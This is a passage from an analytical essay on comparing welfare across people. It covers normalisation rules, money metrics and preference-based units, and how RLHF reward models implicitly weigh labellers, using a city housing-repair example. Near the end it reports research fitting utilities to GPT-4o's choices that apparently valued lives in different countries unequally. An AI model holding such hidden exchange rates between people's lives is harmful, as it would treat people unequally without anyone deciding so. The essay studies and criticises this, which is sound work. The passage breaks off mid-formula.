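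### Which options count, and how likely they are

Variance also depends on how probable each option is. If W has a 1 per cent chance of being available and X, Y and Z share the rest equally, k is 1.57 and Y still beats X. At 5 per cent, k is 1.36 and X beats Y. Splitting one option into two entries can also change the ranking. If W is left out and Y is listed twice, once with blue doors and once with green, k falls to 1.37 when each entry is equally probable, and X beats Y.

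Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by using the decision maker's fundamental prior probabilities, those she would hold before seeing any evidence. The two versions of Y would then split Y's probability between them, and k would return to 1.65. But two designers with different priors could still reach different values of k from the same interviews.

The paper also favours a broad method, which normalises across all the decisions someone might face. Narrow methods normalise within each decision, so they can't reflect that one decision matters more to someone than another. They can also produce cycles, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

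Narrow methods can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose there is a third group of tenants, and the city votes on three proposals. Each proposal gives two groups 1 unit on their own scales and takes 10 from the third, with a different group losing each time. The normalised gains and losses within each decision are all the same size, so every proposal passes by two to one, and each group ends up having gained 2 and lost 10. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation and several other rules that avoid comparing moral theories can similarly recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory. A broad method would reject all three proposals, but to use it the designer would need to know roughly how each repair compares with everything the city might ever do for a tenant, and she rarely knows that.

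### Reasons to exaggerate

If people report their own utilities, range normalisation rewards exaggeration. Group A's tenants honestly rate Y at 0.40. If they rate it at 0 instead, Y's total falls from 1.40 to 1.00 and X wins with 1.33. Group B can respond by rating X at 0, which creates a tie and hides that both groups find their second choice better than nothing.

Variance normalisation penalises exaggeration. If group A rates Y as no better than Z, its standard deviation rises from 4.11 to 4.71, so its support for X counts for less. If a tenant believes that each unit of normalised utility she reports will raise any option's chance of winning by the same amount, she does best to report honestly, with numbers in proportion to her real utilities, because normalisation fixes the variance of her report.

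But if group A knows what group B will report, the lie still works, because X's total is then 2.92 and Y's is 2.41. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The designer can choose a rule that makes lying harder, but that rule may still measure the tenants' gains incorrectly.

### Measuring welfare in money

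Money seems a natural common unit because everyone already uses it. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021) describes two ways to express a person's situation as an amount of money while respecting her own preferences. The money metric is the income she would need, at fixed reference prices, to buy something she likes as much as what she has. Equivalent income is the income that would leave her as well off as she is now if the other aspects of her life were at reference levels, such as perfect health.

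A tenant who earns £2,000 a month and has a damp flat may find this exactly as good as earning £1,700 and having a dry flat. Her equivalent income is then £1,700, and she is willing to pay £300 a month to get rid of the damp.

The problem arises when the designer adds up such payments across people. Suppose a tenant who earns £6,000 would pay £600 for a dry flat, while one who earns £1,500 would pay only £100 because she needs the rest for food and rent. Counted in pounds, the richer tenant's damp is six times as bad. The poorer tenant may suffer just as much from it, but she gives up more to spend each pound. The designer is choosing to count a pound as the same amount of welfare for both tenants, and their willingness to pay can't show that this choice is correct. Cost–benefit analysis usually makes the same choice. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, considers it defensible as a rough proxy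 for overall well-being, but objects that it ignores how well-being is distributed.

Equivalent incomes are more helpful for comparing levels. The two tenants' figures are £5,400 and £1,400, so a rule that favours the worse off would repair the poorer tenant's flat first. But these comparisons depend on the reference value. Suppose two other tenants have damp flats. The first earns £2,000 and would pay £400 for a dry flat, and the second earns £1,900 and would pay £100. If the reference is a dry flat, their equivalent incomes are £1,600 and £1,800, so the first tenant is worse off. If it is a damp flat, their equivalent incomes are the same as their actual incomes, so the second tenant is worse off.

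Adler and Decancq call the choice of reference normative. They report an argument from Fleurbaey and Schokkaert that perfect health is an appealing reference because, if nobody were ill, income alone could determine who was better off. People's different feelings about illness would matter only once some of them were ill. A designer could make the same argument for using a dry flat as the reference. But the argument relies on the view that two healthy people with equal incomes are equally well off, whatever else they want from life.

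Money metrics have a similar problem with reference prices. A low reference price for a good lowers the measured welfare of people who have a lot of it, and goods such as health and political freedom have no market price. Blackorby and Donaldson objected in 1988 that a rule giving extra but limited priority to people with low money-metric welfare can reject a transfer of goods from a richer person to a poorer one. They concluded that such analysis is flawed. Fleurbaey and Maniquet instead took the result as a reason to give the worst off absolute priority. Bosmans and colleagues questioned whether every such transfer is desirable, since the richer person may greatly value something that the poorer person hardly wants.

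### Preferences about being someone else

Money measures start from what each person would give up within her own life. An extended preference compares different people's lives directly, such as preferring to be a tenant in group A under programme X rather than a tenant in group B under programme Y. Harsanyi used these preferences to compare welfare, and assumed that people would share them once they put themselves in everyone's place. Fleurbaey and Zuber, in *Fair Utilitarianism*, describe this assumption as much disputed. A person who values quiet and one who values company may learn everything about two tenants' lives and still disagree about which life they would rather live.

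Adler allows for such disagreement. He pools the extended preferences that everyone in the population would have if they were fully informed and fully rational, and excludes preferences for things that don't affect the well-being of the person living the life. One life is at least as good as another only if every utility function in the pool ranks it at least as high. He uses a similar test for gains and losses, so the city can conclude that B gains more from Y than A loses only if every k in the pool is above 1.5.

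This method counts everyone's preferences, but the result depends on who is in the pool and how the designer imagines them once they are fully informed. It also depends on how the lives are described. Someone who reads only about two tenants' rent and damp has to ignore their health and friendships. Adler says that this works only if the missing details would make little difference to the reader's preferences, and that otherwise the description should be fuller.

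Adler and Decancq describe a method in which a single ethical deliberator sets the common scale by choosing the multiplier and the constant that each person's choices between lotteries leave open. Adler suggests that she pick one very good and one very bad situation, each of which leaves people equally well off whatever their preferences. These might be a sound, dry home and life on the street. If interviews place them at 20 and −20 on group A's scale and at 10 and −10 on group B's, k is 2. Proposing W has no effect, because the two reference situations don't depend on the city's list.

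That is an advantage over range normalisation, but the deliberator has to defend her claim that a dry home is equally good for everyone. A sailor who spends ten months a year at sea may get much less from it than a neighbour who rarely goes out, even if both prefer it to living on the street.

### A unit derived from preferences

Caradonna and Raines try to find a common unit using only people's rankings of social states. They consider states that can vary continuously, such as bundles of goods or lotteries. A transfer φ_t changes any state x into one with t more units of some good, which may be abstract. Adding nothing leaves the state unchanged, and adding t units and then t′ more has the same effect as adding t + t′ at once. The good provides a unit for a utility function u if

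u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state and every feasible amount. Several people's utilities are comparable if one transfer satisfies this equation for all of them.

In the simplest case, everyone's utility is the amount of one good plus some function of another. An extra unit of the first good then raises everyone's utility by 1, however much their tastes for the second good differ. For other preferences, the common unit might come from a transfer that increases every quantity by the same percentage or shifts probability from bad prizes to good ones. Anyone can define such a transfer without mentioning preferences, so Caradonna and Raines call the unit objective.

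A transfer can provide a unit for a person's preferences only if more of the good is always better for her and adding the same amount to two states never reverses her preference between them. Caradonna and Raines prove that every transfer that meets these conditions fits some utility function for those preferences, and that every such function has a transfer that fits it. Choosing the transfer determines the function except for an added constant.

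Caradonna and Raines then ask how a planner should rank states when people's utilities share a unit. If she uses only the comparisons of gains and losses that the unit allows, and also satisfies independence, Strong Pareto and anonymity, she must rank states by the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved a similar theorem in 1977, but they assumed that gains were comparable, whereas Caradonna and Raines give a condition under which a planner can justify treating them as comparable.

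The condition implies that at every state some small change must raise everyone's utility at the same rate, which can be checked. If no change benefits both groups, they have no common unit. The city would be in this position if X and Y were the only options and it could only vary their probabilities. With Z also possible, it can help both groups by making Z less likely.

### Three rules with different units

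Applied to lotteries over X, Y and Z, the method gives different answers depending on which transfer of probability is the common unit. Transferring all the probability from Z to X raises A's welfare by 10 on A's scale and B's by 2 on B's scale. If these count as equal gains, k is 5 and the city picks Y. Transferring it from Z to Y raises A's welfare by 4 and B's by 6. If these count as equal instead, k is 0.67 and the city picks X. Both units meet Caradonna and Raines's conditions, and other transfers that help both groups can produce any positive k.

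Caradonna and Raines find that three well-known rules differ only in their choice of unit. When the unit is a shift of probability between outcomes, the result is a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the weights depend on the direction of the shift. Relative utilitarianism is a special case. In their example, the prizes are amounts of money, everyone prefers more, and the unit is a shift from the smallest prize to the largest. The city's tenants disagree about which programme is best, but shifting probability from Z to X and Y in the proportion 9 to 10 gives the same k as range normalisation, 1.67.

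The Nash function, which multiplies people's gains, comes from a different kind of transfer, one that makes the worst prize less likely by raising the chances of all the others in the same proportion. If the city doubles a 20 per cent chance of repairs to 40 per cent without changing the mix of X and Y, both groups' expected utilities double. The common unit is then a proportional increase, so utilities are measured by the logarithms of the original numbers. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers, so Y wins, as it did under the Nash rule with Z as the fallback.

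For large and varied enough populations, these rules and combinations of them are the only possibilities. Every common unit then gives utilities of the form

uᵢ = (1/a) · ln(a·vᵢ + bᵢ),

up to a constant, where vᵢ is a suitably scaled expected utility. Setting every bᵢ to 0 gives the Nash function, and letting a shrink to 0 gives a weighted sum. Critics of Harsanyi have long objected that nothing singles out expected utilities as the numbers to add. Caradonna and Raines respond that expected utilities and their logarithms are essentially the only ones that can share a unit.

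Caradonna and Raines also use the theory to criticise money metrics. In an example with three households, the richest spends most of its income on one good, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either that good or another. Adding up money metrics favours taxing the other good, but these money metrics can't share a unit, so they consider the sum incoherent. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the sum favours taxing the good that the richest household buys most. That unit makes a pound count for half as much in a household with twice the income. Many people would find this reasonable, but it is still a view about what a pound is worth to different people.

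### Does the unit come from the data?

Caradonna and Raines present their theory against the consensus that welfare comparisons need normative judgments from outside. They do show that preferences can rule out some sums and can link exchange rates that a designer might have wanted to set separately. Suppose a third group gives X and Y utilities of 5 each and Z a utility of 0. If the designer uses the shift from Z to X as the unit, one of this group's units is worth two of A's. If she uses the shift from Z to Y, it is worth 0.8. Once she has chosen k, she can't set the third group's exchange rate freely. As societies become more varied, such restrictions leave a small family of admissible sums.

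But Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that preferences don't determine which sum from that family to use. In the city, which group gets its repairs depends on that choice.

The definition of comparability also excludes one of the possibilities in dispute. If two tenants have identical preferences, a common unit forces their utilities to be identical too, apart from a constant. One tenant's function can't be double the other's, because the same transfer would have to raise it by both t and 2t. Jevons worried about this kind of hidden difference. The theory doesn't show that such differences are absent, only that utilities reflecting them don't meet its definition of comparable.

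This would be a serious fault in a theory of how people feel, but Caradonna and Raines ask only when a planner can consistently treat gains as measured on one scale. Two careful people with different values could both confirm that moving probability from Z to X helps each group, so that much is objective. Whether it helps the groups equally is a further claim. An official who uses this shift as the unit will repair different buildings from one who uses the shift from Z to Y, and to settle their disagreement they would have to discuss what the repairs would do for the tenants' lives.

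## How models trained on human choices compare people

A designer can train a model on people's choices instead of choosing a unit of welfare. Developers of AI assistants often do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, the scores depend on how one person's gain compares with another's, even though nobody has stated that comparison.

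### From many choices to one score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of AI answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. A reward model turns thousands of choices like this into scores.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer y over answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

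P = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by three has a 95 per cent chance. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of these probabilities, so choices can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note.

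Developers usually pool everyone's choices and ignore who made them. The model then treats disagreement as noise around one set of scores. This is reasonable when the question has a right answer and some people get it wrong. But suppose a city trains an assistant to recommend a housing programme, and tenants compare draft recommendations. If every tenant in group A chooses X and every tenant in group B chooses Y, the pooled data look like the choices of one inconsistent person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

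### What the score counts

With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers by a Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

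Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

If the model predicted too few wins for y, raising r(y) would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering r(y) would. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

Suppose the groups in the city are equally large, each tenant picks her group's favourite between X and Y, and both programmes win 95 per cent of their comparisons with Z. X and Y each win half of their comparisons with each other, so both average a 72.5 per cent win rate and receive the same score. If group A supplies 60 per cent of the labellers, the people who make the comparisons, X's average rises to 77.5 per cent and Y's falls to 67.5 per cent. X now scores higher, although neither programme has become better or worse for anyone.

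The scores also depend on which options are listed, as the Borda count does, so adding a cheaper version of X could again break the tie. Halpern and colleagues consider this especially likely with language models, which can phrase one answer in many slightly different ways. In practice, a reward model has limited data and must score answers that nobody has compared, so it only approximates the Borda count.

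Many developers simplify the data further by replacing a split vote on a pair of answers with the majority's choice, so a 51 to 49 split counts as much as a 99 to 1 split. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote.

### When steady answers look like strong feelings

The Borda count doesn't use the strength of anyone's preferences directly, so a designer might fit the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately and add up the results. If someone chooses Y over X with probability p, the formula gives her a gap of

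r(Y) − r(X) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A tenant who chooses Y 95 per cent of the time gets a gap of 2.94, and one who chooses it 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. Adding these numbers treats the first tenant's stake as about seven times the second's.

People often answer more consistently when they care more, but the second tenant might be less consistent because she is tired, reading in her third language, or torn between a leaking roof and a damp wall that both make her ill. The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because doubling what someone has at stake and halving the precision of her answers leaves every probability the same. It would even assign an infinite gap between blue and green doors for a tenant who always chose blue.

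The designer can treat the fitted gaps as comparable stakes only by assuming that everyone answers with the same amount of noise, and this assumption sets the exchange rate k. If group B's tenants answer with twice as much noise as group A's, one unit of B's fitted utility stands for twice as much as one unit of A's, so a designer who added the fitted numbers used half the right value of k.

Pooling everyone's choices creates nearly the opposite problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. Suppose that the majority gain 1 from the first option and the minority lose 10, measured in units that make the Bradley–Terry formula correct for each person. The average effect is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But the share of choices in favour of the option is

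0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−10) = 51.2 per cent,

so the reward model gives it the higher score. Increasing the minority's loss from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the result, because they already choose the other option almost every time.

Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between the answers follow a normal distribution, pooled fitting takes a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of her choices, p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for someone who chooses one way 60 per cent of the time and 0.0475 for someone who does so 95 per cent of the time. Pooling therefore gives less weight to people with more decided preferences, whereas fitting each person separately gives them the largest numbers. The same tenants could gain or lose depending on which method is used, without ever hearing about the choice.

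Later training can also magnify a small difference in scores. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the trained assistant, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(strength × score), where strength is a setting. In the example, the favoured option leads by only 0.047, but at a strength of 100 this lead multiplies the odds in its favour by about 110.

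### Different populations, identical data

Even when everyone answers with the same amount of noise, one choice per person may not reveal the average gain. Suppose that the city asks each tenant once whether she prefers Y to X. If everyone is indifferent, the answers split 50–50 and the average gain from Y is 0. If a quarter of the tenants gain 4 from Y and three quarters lose 0.67, the share choosing Y is

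¼·σ(4) + ¾·σ(−0.67) = 50 per cent,

but the average gain is about +0.5. Reversing the gains and losses produces a third population with the same 50–50 split and an average of −0.5. More tenants would make the estimate of the split more precise without showing which of the three populations the city has.

Gölz and colleagues use an argument of this kind to prove that no method can always find the answer with the highest average utility from one comparison per person. The difficulty is that σ, the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, flattens out as gains grow. A gain of 4 from Y raises a person's probability of choosing it from 50 to 98 per cent, but a gain of 8 adds less than two more points. If the probability rose in a straight line with the gain, one could calculate the average gain from the share of people choosing Y.

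If the city asks each tenant twice, and each answer is independent of the last, half of the tenants give the same answer both times when everyone is indifferent. In the population where a quarter gain 4, about 66 per cent do, so the city can tell the two populations apart. But about 66 per cent also repeat their answer in a population where half gain 1.26 and half lose 1.26, and the average gain there is 0. Two answers to this question therefore still don't determine the average. The second answer would be even less informative if tenants remembered their first and repeated it to be consistent.

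Response times can add information that repeated answers don't provide. In a standard model from psychology, a person making a choice gradually accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence accumulates faster when the gap between the options is larger, so people decide sooner. The table applies this model to the three populations and sets an indifferent person's average response time at 1.

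| Population | Choose Y | Answer the same way twice | Average time, those choosing Y | Average time, those choosing X | Average gain from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A quarter gain 4, the rest lose 0.67 | 50% | 66% | 0.73 | 0.96 | +0.5 |
| Half gain 1.26, half lose 1.26 | 50% | 66% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the second population, the tenants who choose Y answer faster on average, which suggests that some of them have a lot at stake. But this inference assumes that everyone uses the same threshold and gathers evidence equally well, so a fast reader can look like someone with strong preferences. Using response times replaces an assumption about how consistently people answer with one about how quickly they answer, and neither assumption follows from the choices.

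Another approach is to restrict which populations are possible. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so an option favoured by most people's choices also has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore fits scores consistent with as many of the choices as possible, instead of scores that match how often people choose each option. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, its results differed from the population's average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, against 12 per cent for the standard method. The simulation didn't impose symmetry, so the method can be useful even when the assumption isn't exactly true.

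But assuming symmetry rules out the cases that matter most to a minority with a great deal at stake. If 70 per cent gain 1 and 30 per cent lose 10, the spread is asymmetric, and following the majority picks the wrong option. The designer can't tell from the pooled choices whether the tenants' gains and losses are spread this way, so would need some other reason to think they aren't.

If the city could ask each tenant the same questions many times, the Bradley–Terry formula would recover her utilities up to an added constant, as Gölz and colleagues point out. That would solve the problem of the three populations but not that of the tired tenant, because the formula would still measure each person's utilities in units of the noise in her own answers.

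### How much welfare a method can lose

No method can guarantee the best result, so Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the result can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people might get half the average utility they could have had.

Their bounds depend on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. A person with utilities u(y) and u(y′) chooses y with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

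(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

At β = 1, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At β = 5, they choose it 99.3 per cent of the time, and the bound is 2.53. More reliable choices allow greater losses because people who almost always choose the better answer reveal only which answer they prefer, not how much. With two or more comparisons per person, the same bound still applies to a large class of methods, including RLHF.

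Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average when people compare the results, without giving the answers scores. RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the bound, even when developers don't limit how far training can change the model. Developers normally do set a limit, to keep the assistant close to the original model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can even have no bound in terms of β, depending on how developers pick the pairs of answers that people compare.

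These results are valuable because they compare training methods by their effects on people, but they depend on placing everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues note that this condition is weaker than those in earlier work on voting, some of which stretched everyone's utilities to fill the same range. Here, a tenant who hardly cares about the outcome can have utilities of 0.4 and 0.5. But nobody can have more than one unit at stake, and the shared β makes a unit the same size for everyone.

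Suppose these assumptions are wrong, and each unit on group B's scale is really worth three of group A's. Average welfare is then between one and three times the figure the designer calculated. A method with a guaranteed distortion of 2.53 on the assumed scale could have a distortion as high as 7.6 on the correct one, even though the mathematics is still right.

The ratio also depends on where 0 is. If two answers have average utilities of 0.10 and 0.05, choosing the worse one gives a ratio of 2. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities changes no one's choices but reduces the ratio to 1.09. So the city can judge how serious a distortion of 2 is only if 0 means the same thing for everyone, such as that an answer does the person no good.

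Distortion can also be low for the whole population but high for a group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Its method gives people different answers depending on their groups, and compares each group's result with the best single lottery for that group. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning.

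This avoids much of the conflict between groups because two people can receive different coffees, just as an assistant can give one user a brief answer and another a detailed one. But the city has money for only one programme, so it can't give X to group A and Y to group B. The guarantee also relies on adding up utilities within each group, which assumes that the group's members share a scale and a β.

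### Answering as a random labeller would

Distortion measures the total loss but not who bears it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects each person. It describes every answer by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Her welfare from a model is the utility she gets when it chooses between two answers, compared with a random choice between them.

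They prove that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the people who labelled it at random and answers as that person would, including occasional mistakes. This holds if the questions people ask the model have the same distribution as those in training. If 60 per cent of the city's labellers come from group A and everyone chooses reliably, the average effect is the same as if the assistant recommended X 60 per cent of the time. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore decides how much influence each group has.

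The result applies to a model that picks each answer with the probability given by the fitted formula. If a developer trained the assistant harder towards high scores, the chance of X would rise from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and group B would lose almost all of its chance of getting the answer it prefers.

If each person has the same chance of labelling every question, the lottery becomes a random dictatorship as people's choices become perfectly reliable, meaning that one person drawn at random decides. Nobody can then gain by misreporting her preferences, because only the direction of her choices counts. When choices are noisy, someone who exaggerates the strength of her preferences always gains, because choosing her favourite answer more consistently than she honestly would makes that answer more likely.

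A random dictatorship gives everyone an equal say but ignores how much each person has at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. In the worst cases, a minority cares a great deal and a majority weakly prefers the opposite. To estimate how much welfare it loses in practice, they fitted preferences to real choices from four sources.

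| Choices about | Welfare lost under an equal-weight random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 26.0% |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The data on AI answers came from 2,387 annotators, and the food data from 19 people involved in a food charity, who made 45 choices each. In the data on cars and AI answers, people's preferences differed in direction. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction, but their preferences appeared to differ in strength. For example, nearly everyone might favour a patient who would gain more years of life, but some much more consistently than others.

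When people differ mostly in strength of preference, the total depends heavily on how the researchers measured that strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues standardized the features and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, but they describe no further step to put people on a common scale. A participant's apparent strength of preference therefore partly reflects how consistently she answered. People in the kidney study saw some comparisons more than once and changed their answers on 6.9 per cent of the repeats. A participant who changed her answers less often would seem to care more.

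The fitting procedure also affects the numbers, because it includes a penalty that pulls each person's numbers towards 0 to prevent extreme estimates from small samples. The pull is stronger for people who answered fewer questions. In a simple case with one feature, two people who both choose the same way 95 per cent of the time would get 1.81 if they answered 20 questions and 2.81 if they answered 400. The second would appear to care 55 per cent more because she answered more questions. Statisticians have good reasons to use the penalty when predicting choices, but those reasons don't make the numbers comparable between people.

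This uncertainty also affects the losses in the table, because the best possible total is a sum of the fitted utilities. If the participants who choose most consistently don't have the most at stake, a random dictatorship may lose more or less than 15.7 per cent in the kidney case.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a rule that maximises total welfare but doesn't let anyone's welfare fall below a floor. In the data on AI answers, RLHF, random dictatorship and simply maximising the total each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a floor prevents this but lowers average welfare somewhat. The rule gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor, and a few of them accounted for most of the drop in the average.

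Some of these floors don't require comparisons between people. One is the requirement that nobody be worse off than under random choice. Multiplying a tenant's utilities by 3 can't turn a gain into a loss, so a policy that meets this requirement for her on one scale also meets it on the other. The same is true of a rule that lets each person lose up to 5 per cent of the most she could have gained. But a rule that nobody may lose more than 0.1 units depends on the size of each person's unit. A designer who distrusts the fitted scales can therefore still protect people from harm if she uses a floor that doesn't depend on unit size and can justify random choice as the baseline. She would need the scales to choose among the policies that meet that floor.

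### Raters who use the same scale differently

Developers can ask people to score answers directly instead of inferring strength of preference from their choices. PRISM's participants rated answers from 0 to 100. Raj (2026) shows in *PEBS* that some participants spread their ratings widely, some kept them close together, and some gave higher ratings across the board.

Raj starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits two numbers for each of 1,394 raters. The first is how many points the person's rating rises when the model's score rises by one unit, and the second is the rating they give an answer with a score of 0. Since some people rated only a few answers, Raj pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, more strongly where there is less evidence. This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.58 per cent, from 25.5 points to 23.3,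 and by 9.66 per cent on a separate set of ratings of how harmful content is.

The model correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 68.3 per cent of the time, both with and without the correction. Rescaling a person's ratings keeps the answers in the same order, so choices between pairs can't show whether the correction is right.

A designer could use Raj's numbers to put everyone's ratings on a common scale, but this might erase real differences in how much people care about the answers. Suppose one tenant's ratings rise by 20 points for each unit of the model's score and another's rise by 10. Dividing the first tenant's ratings by 20 and the second's by 10 would make them respond equally to better answers. This removes a difference in style if the first tenant simply likes to use the whole scale, but it removes half of what she has at stake if she cares twice as much about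 the quality of the answers. Raj's test can't distinguish between these explanations because both fit her ratings equally well, and the test measures only how well the model predicts those ratings.

The designer also cannot rely on adjusting the ratings of whole groups. Raj compared the estimates with six characteristics, including age, education and region. The only clear link was between gender and the baseline rating, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation. Two tenants from the same demographic group may use the scale as differently as two from different groups.

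### Exchange rates implied by a model's own choices

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to language models' choices in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or in another, then calculated how many lives in one country counted for as much as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States had the same fitted utility as one in Japan.

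No developer had announced this exchange rate, which is a good reason to look for such rates. But its size depends on the same inference as before, from the consistency of a model's choices to the strength of its preferences. Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 61.3 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two differ in utility by 0.46. To express this gap in lives, a researcher needs to know how much the fitted utility rises with the number of people saved. If it rises by 1 each time the natural logarithm of that number rises by 1, saving 1.6 American lives has the same utility as saving one Japanese life. If the model's choices respond only weakly to numbers, and the utility rises by 0.2 instead, it takes ten American lives. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference for one country combined with a weak response to the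 number of people at risk.

The wording of the question also affects the result. When a model must choose one outcome, its answer can't show that it treats the lives as equal, and whatever breaks the tie will appear in the fitted utilities as a preference. A researcher can check for this by swapping the order of the options, rephrasing the question and allowing "neither" as an answer. If the ten-to-one rate disappears, it came more from the test than from the model. If it remains, the developer has objective information about how the model trades lives in such questions, and should correct this serious fault before anyone uses the model to divide help between countries.

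## Stating the assumption in a specification

GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives became known only because researchers calculated it from the model's choices. A developer can instead write down beforehand how a system should compare people. If the specification leaves out k, the software still uses a value for it. Adding group A's numbers to group B's sets k to 1, even if nobody decided on that value.

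Hertweck and colleagues make this argument about fairness in general. They suggest that the usual statistical measures of fairness are tempting because designers can apply them without thinking about values. A designer who leaves such a choice unspecified has still made it implicitly, which makes it harder for others to question.

### What existing frameworks ask designers to state

Their framework asks designers to make six choices openly. The table applies them to the city.

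| Choice | What the city might state |
|---|---|
| How to measure the decision maker's benefit | Money saved on emergency repairs |
| How to measure the benefit to the people affected | Tenants' preferences between programmes |
| Which groups to compare | Groups A and B |
| Which members of those groups have equal claims | Everyone whose home needs repairs |
| What a just distribution is | The best result for the worst-off group |
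| How far to pursue fairness at the decision maker's expense | How much extra the city will spend |

Hertweck and colleagues assume from the start that the effects of decisions on two groups can be compared, and they don't include comparability among the six. They list the difficulty of comparing people's well-being as one of the framework's limitations.

Their example of a bank shows how the assumption can go unnoticed. An applicant gets +10 for a loan she repays and −5 for one she defaults on. Being refused counts as −1 if she would have repaid and 0 if she would not have. The same four numbers apply to women and men, so k is 1. Among people who would repay, the bank then tries to raise the average score of whichever sex does worse.

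The rule favours whichever group has gained less on average from the bank's decisions. Suppose the bank approves 70 per cent of the women who would repay and 80 per cent of the men who would. The women average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 and the men average 7.8, so under the rule the bank should approve more women. If every gain and loss mattered 1.5 times as much to women, their average would be about 10 and the bank should approve more men, even though a loan would do a woman more good.

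Hertweck and colleagues mention that members of a marginalised group might benefit more from a loan, so stakeholders could give each group its own table. But a designer could answer all six questions without noticing that using one table for everyone is a choice. They also note that shifting and rescaling the table doesn't affect the final decisions, which is true when everyone shares a table. If women and men had separate tables, rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 could erase the difference between the tables.

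For the last of the six choices, the framework plots the bank's profit against fairness and lets stakeholders pick a point, without a theory to guide them. Showing two aims separately only postpones the comparison. If the city's officials see that group A loses 6 units and group B gains 4 in moving from X to Y, and they pick Y, they have treated one of B's units as worth at least 1.5 of A's, either because it is a larger amount of welfare or because it matters more. The designer can record that figure and check whether the officials' next decision is consistent with it.

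Chen and Hooker divide the work into three steps. The designer first specifies the decision, including its stakeholders, goals and constraints. She then defines each stakeholder's utility and a social welfare function, which scores every combination of utilities. Finally, she builds the model, either by maximising welfare after a machine-learning system has made its predictions or by including welfare in the system's training objective. None of these steps includes deciding which comparisons between stakeholders are meaningful.

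Chen and Hooker classify social welfare functions by how they treat fairness and efficiency. The functions include the sum, which requires a common unit of welfare, maximin, which requires comparable levels of welfare, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which requires neither. A designer who considers only fairness and efficiency could therefore pick a function that relies on comparisons she can't justify.

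One of the functions gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest:

W = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min),

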